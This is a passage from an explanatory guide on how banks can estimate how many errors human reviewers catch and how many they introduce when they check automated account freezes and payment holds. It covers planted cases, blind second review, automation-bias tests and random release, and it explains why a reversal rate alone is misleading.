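A bank can estimate c and w with planted cases, like those suggested earlier for samples of closed alerts. To test reviews of freezes, it might take cases that investigators have already settled, change the identifying details, and attach a wrong decision to some and a right decision to others. It needs both kinds because a reviewer who lifted every freeze would get a perfect score if all the planted freezes were wrong.

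Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones over several months, and they catch 60 of the wrong ones and overturn five of the right ones.

- Estimate of c: 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%
- Estimate of w: 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 11%

The estimate of w is too imprecise to be useful if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, because review stops helping once w reaches about 3.2%, which is inside the interval. With 1,000 right decisions, of which reviewers overturned 50, the interval would shrink to about 4% to 6.5%, and the bank could conclude that its reviewers were adding errors. The extra 900 reviews would take 150 hours at ten minutes each.

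The planted cases should be rare enough that reviewers behave as usual. If half the decisions an analyst reviews are wrong, she will soon notice and become more suspicious. One planted case in 50 might be a reasonable compromise. The case system must prevent a planted freeze from affecting a real account or leading to a suspicious activity report, and someone has to play the customer if the analyst calls.

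The results should separate serious errors from minor ones. Suppose the bank plants 80 minor errors, such as a misspelt address that raised an alert, and 20 cases in which the software used another customer's records. Reviewers catch 72 of the minor errors and four of the serious ones. They catch 76% of the errors overall but miss 80% of those that could cost somebody a month's wages. Serious errors like these may well be harder to catch.

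A bank can use a blind second review to estimate how many errors an analyst catches in real decisions, even when it doesn't know the right answers. A second analyst gets the same file without the software's decision or the first analyst's conclusion. Suppose the first analyst finds 30 wrongful freezes in a batch, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. If both are right about the freezes they list and work independently, the first analyst caught 18 of the second's 24, so her catch rate (c) is about 75%. The batch would then contain about 40 wrongful freezes (30 / 0.75), including about four that both analysts missed.

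Two analysts with the same training often miss the same errors, which makes the estimate of c too high. The second reviewer should ideally come from another team or have extra evidence, for example from a call to the customer.

The bank can also use blind reviews to measure automation bias. It could give all its analysts the same cases with planted errors, but hide the software's decision from a random half of them. If 70% of the analysts who see a wrong freeze confirm it, and only 40% of the others would have frozen the account, seeing the decision has made analysts much more likely to freeze an account wrongly. In that case the bank could ask analysts to record their own view before they see the software's decision.

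In random release, the bank lets through a small random share of the payments its software flagged for a hold and tracks the outcomes. Later it gives reviewers the files as they stood at the time and compares their answers with those outcomes. This shows what would have happened without the hold, but it is the riskiest method and often unlawful. The bank must exclude every possible sanctions match and any payment the law forbids it to release because of suspected laundering.

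Suppose the bank in the first example releases 1% of its 2,040 daily holds for 30 days:

- Payments released: about 610
- Illicit payments among them: 2% of 610 = about 12
- Harm from those: 12 × $5,000 = $60,000
- Harm avoided by not holding the others for a day: 600 × $40 = $24,000

The 600 innocent payments would give the bank a good estimate of how many wrongful holds its reviewers catch. The 12 illicit payments are far too few to show how often reviewers release a payment they should have held, so the bank would still need planted cases for that. The bank should also repay anyone who loses money in the trial.

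This method suits fraud controls better than AML controls, because laundering can stay hidden. If it does, the bank would count a correct hold as a mistake and mark down the reviewer who recognised the laundering.

### Why a low reversal rate proves nothing alone

A bank might point out that its reviewers reverse only 3% of the software's decisions, and conclude that the software is nearly always right. The reversal rate mixes the machine's errors with the reviewers' own:

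Reversal rate = ec + (1 − e)w

The three invented banks in the table would all report 3%.

| Bank | Machine decisions that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Right decisions they overturn | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | All | None | 0% |
| B | 50% | 6% | None | 47% |
| C | None | None to catch | 3% | 3% |

The reversal rate, which is the share of automated decisions that reviewers overturn, can't alone show managers whether human review catches serious errors. The same rate could occur at a bank with good software and excellent reviewers, a bank with terrible software and reviewers who approve almost anything, or a bank where the reviewers cause all the errors.

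A higher reversal rate doesn't prove that review works either. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers reverse 7.75% of decisions, but 61% of those reversals are mistakes.

Once the bank has measured c and w, it can use the reversal rate to estimate the machine's error rate as (reversal rate − w) / (c − w). In the same example, this gives (7.75% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 5%, the correct rate. However, the estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in w. Measuring w as 4% would give an estimate of 6.7%, and measuring it as 6% would give 3.2%.
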